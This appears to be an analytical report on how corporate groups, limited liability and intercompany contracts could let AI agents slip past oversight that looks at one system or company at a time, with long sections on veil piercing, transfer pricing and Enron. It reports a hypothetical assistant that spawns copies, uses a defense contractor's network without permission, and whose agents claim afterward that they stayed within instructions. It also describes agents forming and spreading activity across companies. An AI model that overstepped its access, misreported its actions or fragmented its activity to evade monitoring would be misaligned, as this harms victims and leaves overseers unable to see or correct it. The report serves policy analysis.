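# Corporate group structures as a way for AI agents to escape per-system oversight

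## Corporate groups, AI agents and oversight of one system at a time

A corporate group is two or more legally separate companies under common control. Most large businesses are corporate groups, but much of the law treats each company separately, with its own contracts, debts and records. Businesses are now giving work to AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal with little human direction by taking actions such as making payments, signing contracts or running software. The people who oversee AI also tend to look at one model, one customer's account or one company's deployment at a time. An agent that works through several companies in a group may therefore take a set of actions that nobody sees as a whole. Banking regulators faced a similar problem decades ago and responded with consolidated supervision, which means supervising the whole group as one unit as well as each company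 in it.

### Companies and groups

The law treats a company as a person that can own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) compares a company to the ship of Theseus, whose planks are replaced one by one, because courts treat the company as the same actor even if its shareholders, managers and staff all change. Its owners also have limited liability, which means they normally lose no more than they invested.

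A company can own property, including shares in other companies, which makes corporate groups possible. A company that controls another, usually by holding enough voting shares to choose its directors, is a parent or holding company. The company it controls is a subsidiary, and companies that share a controller are affiliates. A pure holding company does little except own shares. In the United States, a subsidiary may also be a limited liability company (LLC), a flexible form whose owners are called members.

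Which companies count as part of a group depends on which rules apply. Agarwal, Chen and Utke (2025), in *Determinants of Corporate Organizational Structure*, explain that US accounting rules require a parent to include a company in its accounts once it owns more than half of it or controls it in some other way. US tax law allows two corporations to file together only when one owns at least 80 percent of the other. A parent that owns 60 percent of a corporation must therefore include it in its accounts but cannot file a tax return with it.

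In its annual report to US investors, Toyota (2026) counted 602 subsidiaries on March 31, 2026, 216 in Japan and 386 abroad, but its table of principal subsidiaries names only a few dozen. That count is high but not extreme for a very large company. Sáez and Gutiérrez (2021), in *Corporate Groups*, put the median at 439 subsidiaries for the 50 largest companies in a world stock index. One of Toyota's subsidiaries on March 31 was the truck maker Hino, in which it had 71.92 percent of the ownership but 66.16 percent of the votes. A day later Hino was no longer a subsidiary, because it had combined its business with that of Mitsubishi Fuso, so even an accurate list of a group's companies can be out of date within a day.

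Ordinary firms have far fewer subsidiaries. Agarwal and colleagues used confidential US tax records from 2007 to 2018 to study about 22,000 firms with at least one subsidiary. On average, these firms had about eight domestic subsidiaries and a little over two levels, counting the parent as the first.

Multinational groups often have more layers of ownership. Miricola, Rungi and Santoni (2023), in *One Call Away. Ownership Chains and Ease of Communication in Multinational Enterprises*, mapped nearly 1.8 million subsidiaries of some 227,000 multinational parents as of 2019. Parents held 54 percent of these subsidiaries through at least one other company, and a few chains had more than twelve levels. In the paper's example, QPS Holding, a medium-sized American research-services firm, controls a Serbian company through a chain that runs from a Dutch company to an Austrian one to a Croatian one.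 Five countries' registries each hold one link of that chain.

### Why ordinary firms build groups

Firms form corporate groups partly to contain risk, which is the reason that matters most for AI. Under limited liability, if a venture fails or loses a lawsuit, the loss normally stops at the subsidiary that ran it. Groups can also reduce tax, because a multinational can route profits through a holding company in a country that taxes them lightly. Firms also keep lines of business in separate companies so that they can sell one later or share one with a partner in a joint venture.

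Acquisitions add companies to a group without anyone planning its structure. A buyer commonly acquires a company's shares and keeps it as a subsidiary, with its contracts and staff in place. Licensing also adds companies. Financial regulators usually license a particular company, so a manufacturer that wants to lend to its customers tends to set up a separate lender. Toyota's principal subsidiaries include finance or leasing companies in Japan, the United States, the Netherlands, Thailand and Australia.

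It is not settled how much each motive matters. When Agarwal and colleagues tested which features of a firm go with having more subsidiaries, the complexity of its business had the most consistent association, while the results for tax and financing were mixed. Miricola and colleagues found no clear link between a subsidiary's place in the chain and its tax burden. They did find that the further down the chain a subsidiary sits, the fewer working hours it shares with head office. They suggest that supervising a distant company is costly, so the parent puts another company in between to supervise it. These are correlations, and other economists do find that firms use long chains to exploit tax treaties. Still, an overseer who treated many layers as a sign of concealment would suspect most of the world's large businesses.

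The same research shows that outsiders can see little of this. Many wholly controlled subsidiaries exist only on paper, as Agarwal and colleagues put it, with almost no reporting of their own. US public companies must publish a list of subsidiaries, but the list doesn't show who owns whom within the group, and some firms omit subsidiaries they should include. Private firms don't have to publish a list. The tax authority has much better information, so the study had to rely on its records.

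### Models, systems, agents and running copies

"The AI" can mean at least four things, and a rule written for one of them may miss the others.

A model is a trained neural network, stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. It does nothing until somebody runs it. An AI system is a model together with the software around it, such as standing instructions, a memory, an interface and connections to other programs. Thousands of businesses can build different systems on one model. An agent is a system that someone has given a goal and the means to act on it, such as a company email address, a payment account or permission to run code. The International Organization for Standardization defines an agent more loosely, as any automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts toward its goals. A running copy, or instance, is one execution of the agent, with its own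 task and working memory. An operator can start a hundred instances and shut them all down within a few hours.

Agents can also start copies on their own, or pass work to subagents that run on other developers' models. Arbel and colleagues open with an invented case in which a man lets his AI assistant improve his home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a second company's model and sends out a cluster of cheap open-source agents. Three months later the FBI comes to the man's door because one of the agents had been using a defense contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and the rest report that they stayed within their instructions. Whether this was one agent, eighteen or several dozen depends on whether one counts models, running copies or shared goals. A swarm like this is plausible, since the developers of the Kimi K2.5 model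 advertise that it can direct up to 100 subagents.

Arbel and colleagues compare AIs with people who set up subsidiaries of subsidiaries to avoid liability. They expect AIs to obscure responsibility in much the same way, by multiplying the number of entities involved. They add that starting a new copy of a model is "millions of times easier" than manufacturing a corporate identity. The figure is rhetorical, but the difference is real, and it makes companies easier to oversee. Forming a company creates an entry in a public register, with a date and usually an address, while starting a copy is recorded only in a private log, if the operator keeps one.

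### Oversight of one system at a time

Per-system oversight means rules or monitoring applied to one AI system, one deployment or one company at a time. It comes in two forms.

One form of per-system oversight is legal duties that attach to a system or to its provider, the business that develops it or puts it on the market. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks from their models, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control. It is clear who must meet such a duty, and the duty stays with the model and its developer wherever the model is used. Arbel and colleagues point out that SB 53 leaves open how to attribute an evasion when the system is running as millions of copies.

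The other form is monitoring, by both the developer and the operator. A developer that sells access to its model over the internet can watch what passes through each customer's account. The operator, the business that deploys the agent, can log what the agent does with the business's money, files and software. The developer sees many customers but only the activity that reaches its model, while the operator sees much more of the activity in one deployment.

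Both forms work well when the problem is confined to one company. If an agent in a company's accounts department starts paying false invoices, the evidence is in that company's logs, and people there can stop it. Problems are harder to catch when they appear only in the combined activity of several companies. Suppose a manufacturer, a lender and a trucking firm belong to one parent, and each has its own account with an AI developer and its own deployment of the same agent. Unless somebody has told the developer about the common parent, it sees three unrelated customers. Each company's staff see only their own company's work, and the financial regulator sees only the lender. They may all be doing their jobs properly, but none of them is responsible for examining the group as a whole.

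### Three ways an agent and a group can meet

The idea of AI "hiding behind companies" covers three situations, which differ in who makes the decisions and in what would have to be true for them to arise.

(a) *People use a corporate group to shield themselves from liability for what their AI does.* An owner might place a risky agent in a subsidiary with few assets, so that anyone the agent harms finds little to collect. Humans make every decision that matters here, so the agent needs no information about which company it works for. They use limited liability much as owners did long before AI. Arbel and colleagues think the temptation will be general, since everyone who makes or uses an AI risks liability for it and would, other things equal, prefer its actions to be hard to trace to them. The overseer needs to find out who owns the subsidiary and whether that owner can be held responsible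 for it.

(b) *A firm deploys an agent across an existing group, and the agent works in many companies at once.* No one intends to hide anything. A purchasing agent that buys for forty subsidiaries might take most of the world's supply of some component, while each subsidiary's own order looks modest. Human managers have limits that would slow this down. If Miricola and colleagues are right, even the number of waking hours that two offices share affects how a group is structured. An agent can run at any hour, so it can be active at every level of a chain of companies at once. The gap in oversight comes from an ordinary division of labor, and the parent could close much of it by choosing to look across the group.

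(c) *An agent itself obtains companies and spreads its activity among them.* In *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025), an ACAMS Today column for specialists in financial crime, Andres Knobel of the Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against financial secrecy, describes how this might begin. Someone asks an agent to design the most appealing shoe. The agent concludes that sales are the best test of appeal and that it needs a company to sell shoes. Knobel worries that such an agent could create hundreds of companies, each with limited liability, and that the threat of prison would not deter it. He wants countries to require a human with a verified identity for every company formation or transfer of ownership. He acknowledges that companies created and run by AI with no human behind them are still hypothetical.

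Shielding by people and deployment across an existing group need no new law and no unusual behavior from the AI. The companies already exist, or a lawyer can form them in a day, and the agent only has to do the work its operator gives it. An agent will gather companies for itself only if two further conditions hold. Some jurisdiction's law, or a registry's failure to check, must let software control a company in practice, and the way the agent pursues its goal must make several companies more useful to it than one or none.

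The idea that software might have such access predates today's agents. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, Shawn Bayern (2014) argued that Bitcoin lets a program hold wealth without a bank account in any person's name, and that an LLC with no members could give such a program a legal form. In *Algorithmic Entities*, Lynn LoPucki (2018) warned in reply that companies without human controllers would be most successful in crime. LoPucki also pointed out, as Bayern had, that an algorithm in control of one company could form more of them and put other algorithms in charge.

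## How separate companies limit who pays for harm

If an agent working for a subsidiary causes harm, limited liability normally protects the parent, even if the parent chose the agent and took the profits. The leading case involved a London boot business.

In 1892 Aron Salomon sold his business to a new company. He held 20,001 of its 20,007 shares, and his wife and five of his children held one each. The company also owed him £10,000 of the price as a secured loan. It soon failed, without enough left to pay its ordinary suppliers. Two lower courts held Salomon liable for those debts because they thought the company was only Salomon under another name. In *Salomon v A Salomon & Co Ltd* (1897) the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reversed them. The company had met the legal requirements for registration, so it was a separate person and its debts were its own. Watson (2026) points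 out in *Reining in Big Tech Corporations* that courts have applied the rule consistently since then and do not require shareholders to be human. A parent company therefore has the same protection from its subsidiary's debts that Salomon had from his company's.

### A barrier that works in both directions

Hansmann and Kraakman (2000), in *The Essential Role of Organizational Law*, describe a company as a pool of assets kept separate from its shareholders' own. Limited liability stops the company's creditors from taking the shareholders' homes and savings. A second protection covers the company's assets. If a shareholder goes bankrupt, her creditors can take her shares but not the company's machines, on which the company's own creditors have first claim. Hansmann and Kraakman think this second protection matters more, since businesses could not in practice create it by contract.

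Hansmann and Kraakman give the example of a holding company that owns a hotel chain and an oil business through two subsidiaries. Its board controls both businesses just as it would if they were divisions of one company. But if the oil subsidiary fails, its creditors have no claim on the hotels or the holding company. Hansmann and Kraakman see a benefit in this for firms that deal with only one of the businesses. A firm that supplies the hotels with linen can judge how a hotel chain is doing but knows little about oil, so it will offer better terms if an oil disaster cannot bankrupt the hotels. They also warn that if the hotels get into trouble, the holding company may be tempted to drain their assets before the suppliers can collect. Several legal doctrines exist to prevent this, but none works perfectly.

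A linen supplier chooses its customers and can ask for a deposit or a guarantee from the customer's parent company, but someone who lives beside a refinery never chose to deal with the company that runs it. Limited liability is hardest to defend when the creditor is the victim of an accident. Many of the harms people fear from AI agents would also fall on strangers.

### The case for limited liability

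Without limited liability, someone who bought $5,000 of shares in a drug developer could lose her house over a decision she had no part in. She would have to watch the managers closely and perhaps check how rich her fellow shareholders were. She would be unwise to spread her savings over many companies, and risky but useful ventures would struggle to raise money.

The argument for limited liability is strong for human investors but weaker for a parent company. Hansmann and Squire (2016), in *External and Internal Asset Partitioning*, compare separating a firm's assets from its investors' assets with separating assets among the companies in a group. They find that separation within a group brings fewer benefits and often costs more. A parent that owns all of a subsidiary already controls it, and nobody trades the subsidiary's shares. The parent's own shareholders would have limited liability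 even if the whole group were a single company.

The protection has also not always been complete. Hansmann and Kraakman note that until 1931 California made each shareholder liable for a proportional share of a corporation's unpaid debts. In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, shareholders in many US banks had to pay an additional amount, up to the face value of their shares, if the bank failed. Legislators can therefore adjust limited liability for one kind of company without abolishing it for the rest.

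Limited liability also leaves people responsible for their own wrongdoing. A driver who carelessly runs someone over in a company truck is personally liable, along with the employer. A director who lies to a lender is personally liable for fraud. This personal responsibility makes limited liability easier to accept, but it requires a human wrongdoer.

### Why a subsidiary with few assets takes too little care

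Economists call people or companies "judgment-proof" if they cannot pay in full for the harm they cause. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that such parties have too little reason to be careful, because they can lose no more than their assets, however much they owe.

Suppose a subsidiary uses an agent to run a plant where an accident would do $100 million of harm. The chance of an accident this year is 3 percent, and a $1 million safeguard would cut it to 1 percent. The safeguard is worth buying because it prevents $2 million of expected harm. Suppose also that the company is under strict liability, meaning it must pay for any accident it causes, even if it wasn't careless.

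| | Company that can pay $100m | Subsidiary with $10m |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payment without the safeguard | 3% × $100m = $3m | 3% × $10m = $0.3m |
| Expected payment with the safeguard | 1% × $100m = $1m | 1% × $10m = $0.1m |
| Saving from the safeguard | $2m | $0.2m |
| Worth paying $1m for? | Yes | No |

The safeguard would save the subsidiary more than it cost only if the subsidiary had more than $50 million in assets. Even honest managers could decide to skip it by comparing its cost to the company with the company's expected savings.

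Limited assets also distort the decision whether to run the plant. Even with the safeguard, the plant costs society $2 million a year, $1 million for the safeguard and $1 million in expected harm, so it should run only if it is worth more than that. The subsidiary faces an expected cost of only $300,000, so it will run the plant for a gain of $500,000 and leave other people with most of the risk.

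Many accident cases are decided under a negligence rule, where a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Shavell found that the problem is milder under this rule. A subsidiary that buys the safeguard owes nothing even if an accident happens, so the safeguard saves it the whole $0.3 million. That is still less than the safeguard costs, but the safeguard now pays for itself once the subsidiary has about $33 million, instead of $50 million.

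Compulsory insurance can restore the incentive, but only if the insurer can observe how careful the company is. An insurer that could check for the safeguard would charge about $3 million without it and $1 million with it, so the subsidiary would buy the safeguard. An insurer that could not check would charge the same either way. The subsidiary would then have even less reason to be careful than without insurance, since it would no longer be risking its own $10 million. For AI agents, the effect of compulsory insurance would depend largely on whether insurers could verify how a company supervises them. Shavell also considers requiring a minimum level of assets, though this would shut out firms that could easily pay for the expected harm but not the worst case.

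These calculations leave out several factors. A parent may rescue a subsidiary to protect its own reputation, and regulators can require the safeguard directly. But contracts within a group can move risk to the company with the least to lose. How much the incentive matters depends on how easily victims can make the parent pay.

### Veil piercing

A court pierces the veil when it makes an owner pay the company's debts despite limited liability. American judges usually look for control so complete that the company had no real existence of its own, and for some fraud or injustice that would follow from treating the company and owner as separate. As evidence, they consider whether the owner gave the company too little money for its risks, mixed the company's funds with their own, or ignored formalities such as separate records and board meetings. English courts are stricter, and since *Prest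 v Petrodel* (2013) they have pierced the veil only when someone uses a company to evade an existing obligation.

Robert Thompson's 1991 study of about 1,600 American cases found that courts pierced the corporate veil in roughly 40 percent of them, though never against the shareholders of a publicly traded company. Peter Oh's 2010 study of nearly 3,000 cases found a rate of almost half. John Matheson's 2009 study, which covered only parents and subsidiaries, found a rate of about a fifth. All three counted disputes that ended in a written opinion. They exclude victims who settled or whose lawyers advised them not to sue, so an injured person's chance of getting a parent company to pay may be quite different from these rates.

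Judges' reasons are hard to predict. In 2014 Jonathan Macey and Joshua Mitts argued that three policy goals explained the case law, rather than thin capital or neglected formalities. Douglas Barnard and Oh retested this in work summarized in their CLS Blue Sky Blog post, *Humans, Machines, and the Corporate Veil*. They classified 1,000 opinions by hand and predicted the outcomes of 16,202 more using a statistical model whose inputs included a language model's classifications. Capital and formalities mattered, but combinations of words and phrases mattered more than any single factor. They conclude that judges reason more conditionally than a checklist suggests.

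The amount of capital is probably the more useful of these signs for an overseer. Software can keep separate minutes and ledgers for hundreds of companies at almost no cost, so tidy records will become weaker evidence that a subsidiary is a real business. Running a dangerous operation with very little money or insurance remains a warning sign regardless of who keeps the subsidiary's books.

### The parent's own conduct

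A parent can also be liable for its own actions, and the court then doesn't need to pierce the corporate veil. The main American case concerned a polluted chemical plant in Michigan that had belonged to a subsidiary of CPC International, a food company later renamed Bestfoods. Under a federal law known as CERCLA or Superfund, whoever operated a toxic site can be required to pay for its cleanup. Some appeals courts had treated a parent as an operator if it controlled the subsidiary, or merely had the power to.

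The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that approach in *U.S. v. Bestfoods* (1998). The justices held unanimously that a parent company is directly liable only if it operated the facility, and that owning and supervising the subsidiary in the normal way is not enough. A parent does operate the facility if people who are officers of both companies run it on the parent's behalf, or if the parent's agents manage it while holding no position at the subsidiary. An employee of the parent, CPC, who had no job at the subsidiary had played a prominent part in handling the plant's toxic risks, so the justices sent the case back for the lower courts to examine his role.

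State courts have applied similar reasoning to accidents. Law Journal Newsletters' *Parent Corporations and Their Subsidiaries' Liabilities* (2008) describes *Forsythe v. Clark USA*, a case about the deaths of two employees of a subsidiary, in which the Illinois Supreme Court held that a parent could be directly liable for its own negligence. Both courts stressed that a parent is normally not liable if it was not actively involved.

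*Bestfoods* also let economists test Shavell's theory. The decision gave parents new protection in the parts of the country where appeals courts had used the broader tests, and changed little elsewhere. Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared subsidiaries' plants in the two kinds of region, using data on 6,953 parent companies. Over the next five years, plants whose parents had gained protection increased their toxic ground pollution by 5 to 9 percent relative to the others. They also made 15 to 17 percent fewer pollution-reducing changes to their production processes. Output and employment did not measurably change, so increased production did not cause the extra pollution. Most of the effect came from financially weaker subsidiaries, as Shavell's model predicts.

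This is good evidence that liability rules within corporate groups affect how much care companies take. The effect was modest, probably because environmental regulators still had other powers over the plants. The evidence also comes from one industry-wide problem in one country, so it shows the direction of the incentive better than how large it would be for AI.

### A parent's duty of care

English law once looked very favorable to parent companies. Cape Industries, an English asbestos group, sold asbestos in the United States through subsidiaries. Workers at a Texas factory won a judgment against Cape in an American court and tried to enforce it in England. In *Adams v Cape* (1990) the Court of Appeal refused to enforce it, holding that Cape was not present in the United States merely because its subsidiary was, and that a group may lawfully use a subsidiary to keep future liabilities away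 from the parent.

Claimants have since made progress by arguing instead that the parent itself owed them a duty of care. In 2012 Cape lost such a case to a former employee of a subsidiary, because it had known that his workplace was unsafe and had taken some responsibility for health and safety across the group.

The UK Supreme Court extended the argument to people outside the group. In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), about 1,800 Zambian villagers sued over pollution from a copper mine run by a subsidiary of Vedanta, a British company. The judges allowed the claim against Vedanta to go ahead. Their decision depended on how far the parent had actually taken over, supervised or advised on the running of the mine, and Vedanta had published material claiming responsibility for environmental standards throughout the group. In *Okpabi v Shell* (2021), the court took the same approach to a claim by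 more than 40,000 Nigerians over oil spills. It added that the parent's internal documents could be important evidence, and that lower courts should not dismiss such claims before seeing them. Both rulings decided only that the claimants had an arguable case, so neither held a parent liable.

*Adams* remains good law on veil piercing, but the later cases allow claims against a parent without piercing the veil. They suit a parent that selects one AI agent, writes its instructions and deploys it in every subsidiary. Such a parent has done more than own shares, and the instructions and logs would be the kind of internal record the judges in *Okpabi* wanted to see.

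When liability depends on involvement, a parent company that sets safety standards for its subsidiaries and checks whether they follow them takes on more legal risk than one that leaves them alone. A cautious lawyer may therefore advise the parent to supervise less closely. Anyone who wants parents to monitor agents across a whole group would need to remove this incentive, for example by making supervision compulsory.

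### Enterprise liability

Enterprise liability treats a group as one debtor, so that a victim of one company can collect from the others. William Carlton ran a New York taxi fleet through ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance of $10,000 per cab. One of the cabs injured a pedestrian, who sued Carlton and all of the companies. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), the state's highest court said that if the companies were really fragments of one business, all of them might be liable for the accident. To pierce the corporate veil and reach Carlton's personal assets, the pedestrian would have to prove that Carlton had run the business as his own rather than as the companies'. The court found the complaint against Carlton inadequate but let the pedestrian try again.

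American courts seldom go this far. Hansmann and Squire argue that courts should be more willing to set aside a barrier between two companies in a group than one between a company and its human investors. They think the case for ignoring the barriers within a group is stronger when affiliates have guaranteed one another's debts to favored lenders, because the group has already given up those barriers for some creditors and would only be losing them for everyone else.

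European competition law comes closer to full enterprise liability. In *Akzo Nobel* (2009) the EU's highest court confirmed that regulators may presume that a parent decisively influences a subsidiary it wholly owns, and may fine the parent for the subsidiary's part in a cartel. The parent can try to prove otherwise. The burden of proof is therefore on the company that holds the records, which helps outsiders who cannot see how the group makes decisions.

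Even a whole group may be unable to pay. Akey and Appel mention the chemical company Lyondell, which faced a federal cleanup claim of $4.8 billion. It went bankrupt, and the government recovered only a fraction of that amount. If an AI agent caused harm on that scale, access to the parent's assets would compensate the victims only in part.

### When an AI agent made the decision

Most of these doctrines assume that a person made the harmful decision. In *Fiduciary Black Boxes*, a 2026 conference abstract, Kanojia argues that AI agents break this assumption. An employer is liable for an employee's wrong because the employee acted carelessly or on purpose, but an agent has no state of mind that a court knows how to judge. It may also be impossible to reconstruct why the agent acted as it did. The company can then profit from the agent while nobody meets the legal conditions for blame.

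When an AI agent causes harm, victims can still argue that people were careless in choosing the agent, giving it too much authority or failing to watch it, and strict liability does not depend on anyone's state of mind. But a careless truck driver is personally liable even if the employer has little money, whereas an agent has no assets and cannot go to prison. With no human wrongdoer to pursue, victims depend more heavily on what the company can pay.

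Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the A-corp, which AIs would run and identified humans would own. Owners would have limited liability by default, so they would risk only the money they invested. Courts could pierce the veil, making owners personally liable, if the company had too little capital, mixed its funds with the owners' or served as cover for fraud. Limited liability would not protect a human who ordered wrongdoing or carelessly built a dangerous system. Because new entities are so easy to create, Arbel and colleagues want courts to pierce the veil readily, and they would accept unlimited liability if it proved necessary. Delaware's draft bill for Artificial Intelligence Companies (AICs) would also shield owners.

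One defense of limited liability is that owners often could not have prevented what an agent did, and punishing them in those cases would deter nothing. But Shavell's analysis suggests that liability can still influence whether owners deploy an agent, and how widely, even if they cannot control its every action. An owner who can lose only $10 million will deploy agents whose expected harm is greater than their benefit. The argument for limited liability is therefore weakest for very dangerous uses, where the decision to deploy matters most.

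Kanojia would keep shareholders' limited liability and put the burden on directors. If an agent did something that would have made a human officer liable for breach of duty, the law would presume the directors negligent. They could rebut this by showing that they had proper controls, had assessed the risks and had a way to pass problems up to humans. Boards would also have to audit their AI systems and record the results, and companies could set a capped indemnity in advance for the harm their systems might do. Kanojia argues that none of this undermines *Salomon*, because limited liability was meant to protect shareholders from a company's debts, not to excuse directors from overseeing the tools they choose.

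The presumption against directors would help victims who lack evidence, since directors can see far more of how an agent works. But it would fit a single company better than a group, where the parent's board may choose the agent and write its instructions while the subsidiary's directors merely approve its use. A presumption against the subsidiary's directors alone would fall on people who had little say in the decision and may have little money to pay for the harm. It would have to cover the parent's directors too whenever they had made those choices.

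## How contracts between group companies move work and risk

A parent company usually controls a subsidiary by owning its shares, but much of what the subsidiary does depends on its contracts with other companies in the group. One company may employ the engineers while others own the patents, borrow the money or keep the customer records. An auditor or regulator responsible for only one of these companies usually sees only that company's side of each contract.

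### The main intercompany contracts

Under a service agreement, one company does work for another, such as payroll, purchasing or running software, and charges for it. The company receiving the service usually remains legally responsible for the work. If a licensed lender has a sister company screen its loan applicants, the lender still answers to the financial regulator for the rejections. The regulator can read the contract, the invoices and any reports the lender receives. But the staff, software and working files belong to a company the regulator may not supervise, so its access to them may depend on whether the lender kept a right to inspect them.

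An intellectual property license lets one company use a patent, brand or piece of software that another owns, usually for a royalty. One company might own an AI model and license it to a dozen affiliates. An auditor of one affiliate could see what the affiliate pays and how it uses the model, but not how the owner trained the model or when the owner last changed it.

A loan moves cash to the borrower, while the lender takes the risk that the borrower won't repay. The lender's auditor sees a promise to repay, say, $50 million, but its value depends on the borrower's finances, which are in another company's books. The borrower's auditor can see when the debt falls due, but not whether the parent would ever let the lender demand repayment.

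Guarantees are easier to miss because no money has to move when the companies sign. A parent may promise to pay a subsidiary's bank if the subsidiary can't. The debt stays in the subsidiary's accounts, but much of the risk is now the parent's. To someone looking only at the subsidiary, it may seem to be a weak company that borrows surprisingly cheaply. The parent's payments may show no sign of the guarantee until the subsidiary defaults.

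A data-processing agreement moves records between group companies. EU data protection law distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. The two need a binding written agreement even if they are sister companies. The processor must follow documented instructions, allow the controller to audit it, and delete or return the data when the work ends. The controller remains responsible, but the detailed logs may exist only on the processor's computers. This contract may matter more than the others to someone investigating an AI agent, because it affects where the evidence is and who may ask for it.

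### Transfer pricing

A group can choose the prices in these contracts, which affects how much tax it pays. Suppose a subsidiary in a country with a 25 percent tax rate pays a royalty to an affiliate taxed at 5 percent. Each extra $1 million of royalty cuts the subsidiary's tax by $250,000 and raises the affiliate's by $50,000, so the group saves $200,000 without changing its operations.

Tax authorities respond with the arm's-length rule, under which they compare prices within a group to what unrelated firms would have paid. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, publishes the main guidelines on setting these prices, known as transfer pricing. Its chapter on the *Arm's Length Principle* justifies the rule on the grounds that market forces normally set the terms between independent firms but may not do so within a group. Officials therefore look for a similar deal between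 independent firms, or compare the group companies' profit margins with those of independent firms.

Some contracts have no similar contract to compare them with. The OECD acknowledges in its *Statement of the arm's length principle* that the principle is hard to apply to unique intangible assets and specialized services, which would include many dealings in AI. One solution is to divide the companies' combined profit between them. For services, the OECD (2017) also raises the more basic question of whether one company did anything for the other at all.

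A subsidiary of a strong group can often borrow cheaply because banks expect the parent to rescue it. If officials price a loan using the whole group's credit rating, they abandon the rule's assumption that the subsidiary is a separate firm. A specialist quoted in International Tax Review's *The OECD releases final TP guidance on financial transactions* worried that group ratings could override the separate-company approach in this way.

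Transfer pricing rules are useful to overseers because they make groups record which company does the work, owns the assets and bears the risk. Many countries require large groups to give this record to tax authorities. However, other regulators don't normally receive it, and the rules test only whether the companies pay each other what unrelated companies would. Two companies could meet that test and still divide a dangerous activity so that neither company's regulator recognized it.

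### Consolidated accounts

Consolidated accounts present a parent and its subsidiaries as if they were a single business. They are the oldest remedy for the problem of seeing a group only one company at a time. Most countries outside the United States prepare them under international standards, in this case the IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 10 Consolidated Financial Statements* (2011), known as IFRS 10.

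Under IFRS 10, an investor controls a company only if it has three things:

- power, meaning existing rights that let it direct the activities that most affect the company's returns;
- exposure to variable returns, meaning that it gains or loses depending on how the company performs;
- a link between them, meaning that it can use its power to affect its own returns.

A bank that lends to a company can lose money if the company fails, but it normally can't direct the business, so it doesn't control the company. A manager who runs a fund for a modest fee doesn't control it either, because the manager directs it mainly for other people's benefit.

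Under the test, an investor can have power through contracts, regardless of who owns the shares, even if it has never used that power. The investor must also consider whether other parties are acting on its behalf. The standard gives examples of parties that might be, such as one that got its stake through a loan from the investor, or one that can't finance itself without the investor's support. The investor must reassess control if the facts change.

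Once the group has identified its subsidiaries, its accountants add the companies' figures together and remove the transactions between them. Suppose company A bills its sister company B $10 million for a service that cost A $8 million in wages. Neither company has sold anything to an outsider.

| $ million | A alone | B alone | Internal dealings removed | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 10 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
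| Expenses | 8 | 10 | −10 | 8 |
| Profit or loss | 2 | −10 | 0 | −8 |

A lender that saw only A's accounts would see a profitable company with $10 million in revenue, but the group as a whole has no revenue and has spent $8 million.

Removing internal dealings makes the totals right, but it also removes the contract between A and B from the group's results. Investors rarely mind, because they want to know what the group earned and owes. Someone overseeing AI agents may need to see the internal dealings, since they show which company's agent did what for whom. Accountants still have the underlying records, which they need to match A's sale with B's purchase, but the published accounts won't contain them.

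### Enron and the boundary of the group

Consolidated accounts must also include the right companies to be accurate. Enron, a Houston energy company, collapsed in 2001 after admitting that it had left out entities it should have included. Most of what follows comes from *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), the account of three Enron directors who investigated for the board.

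Enron was investing in projects that would take years to pay off, but more debt would have endangered the good credit rating its trading business needed. It therefore put many investments into special purpose entities, which were set up for a limited task and could borrow in their own names. Enron could leave such an entity out of its accounts if an independent owner controlled it and had invested equity worth at least 3 percent of the entity's assets, and if that money stayed at risk throughout. The staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, regarded 3 percent as a minimum that might not always be enough.

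In 1993 Enron and CalPERS, California's public pension fund, each put $250 million into an investment partnership called JEDI. They controlled it jointly, so its debt stayed off Enron's balance sheet. In 1997 Enron arranged to buy out CalPERS for $383 million and needed a new outside partner. Andrew Fastow, who ran Enron's finance group, proposed to manage the new partner himself. Lawyers advised that Enron would have to disclose this to shareholders, so Michael Kopper, an employee who reported to Fastow, managed the new entity, called Chewco, instead.

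Enron and Kopper found no outside investors. Chewco raised $240 million through a loan from Barclays that Enron guaranteed, and $132 million through an advance from JEDI. The remaining $11.5 million was supposed to be the independent 3 percent. Kopper put in about $125,000, and Barclays provided the rest through two companies, Big River and Little River. The documents referred to "yield" rather than interest, so that Barclays could treat the money as a loan while Enron treated it as equity. Barclays also demanded $6.6 million in cash collateral, which JEDI supplied. That left at most $4.9 million at risk, or about 1.3 percent of the total.

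Barclays knew about the cash because it had asked for it. The chief executive of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, testified that his firm had known that a large financial institution supplied $11.4 million, but not that cash backed it. Enron's directors approved the guarantee after seeing a diagram that included $11 million of equity but didn't show its source. Years later, many people who had worked on the deal for Enron said they couldn't remember the cash, although others said people had discussed it openly.

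Independent firms would probably not have agreed to the prices in the contracts around Chewco. Chewco paid Enron $17.4 million in a year for the guarantee, a fee not based on the risk involved. It also paid Kopper's company $500,000 a year for management, though for most of the period an Enron employee did the work on Enron's time. JEDI also owed Enron an annual management fee. In 1998 Enron and Chewco renamed 80 percent of it a "required payment". The amount didn't change, but Enron immediately recorded $25.7 million of income that it would otherwise have recorded over several years.

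In 1999 the board let Fastow, by then chief financial officer, set up and run two more partnerships, LJM1 and LJM2, which did more than 20 deals with Enron. The first deal concerned shares in an internet company, Rhythms NetConnections, that Enron had bought for $10 million and that were now worth about $300 million. Enron couldn't sell them yet and wanted protection in case the price fell. An entity under LJM1 promised to buy them at $56 each. The promise was valued at $104 million, but the entity had only $3.75 million in cash and about $80 million of Enron's own stock to back it. Enron was in effect insuring itself, because the entity couldn't pay if Enron's stock and the Rhythms stock fell together.

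Enron repeated the idea on a larger scale with four entities called the Raptors, in which LJM2 invested. Powers and colleagues believe these deals inflated Enron's reported earnings by almost $1 billion in just over a year. Enron also sold interests in seven assets to LJM1 and LJM2 near the ends of two quarters in 1999, and later bought five of them back. Fastow made at least $30 million from the partnerships. The board had told two senior officers to review every deal, but both interpreted their roles narrowly, and no manager took overall responsibility.

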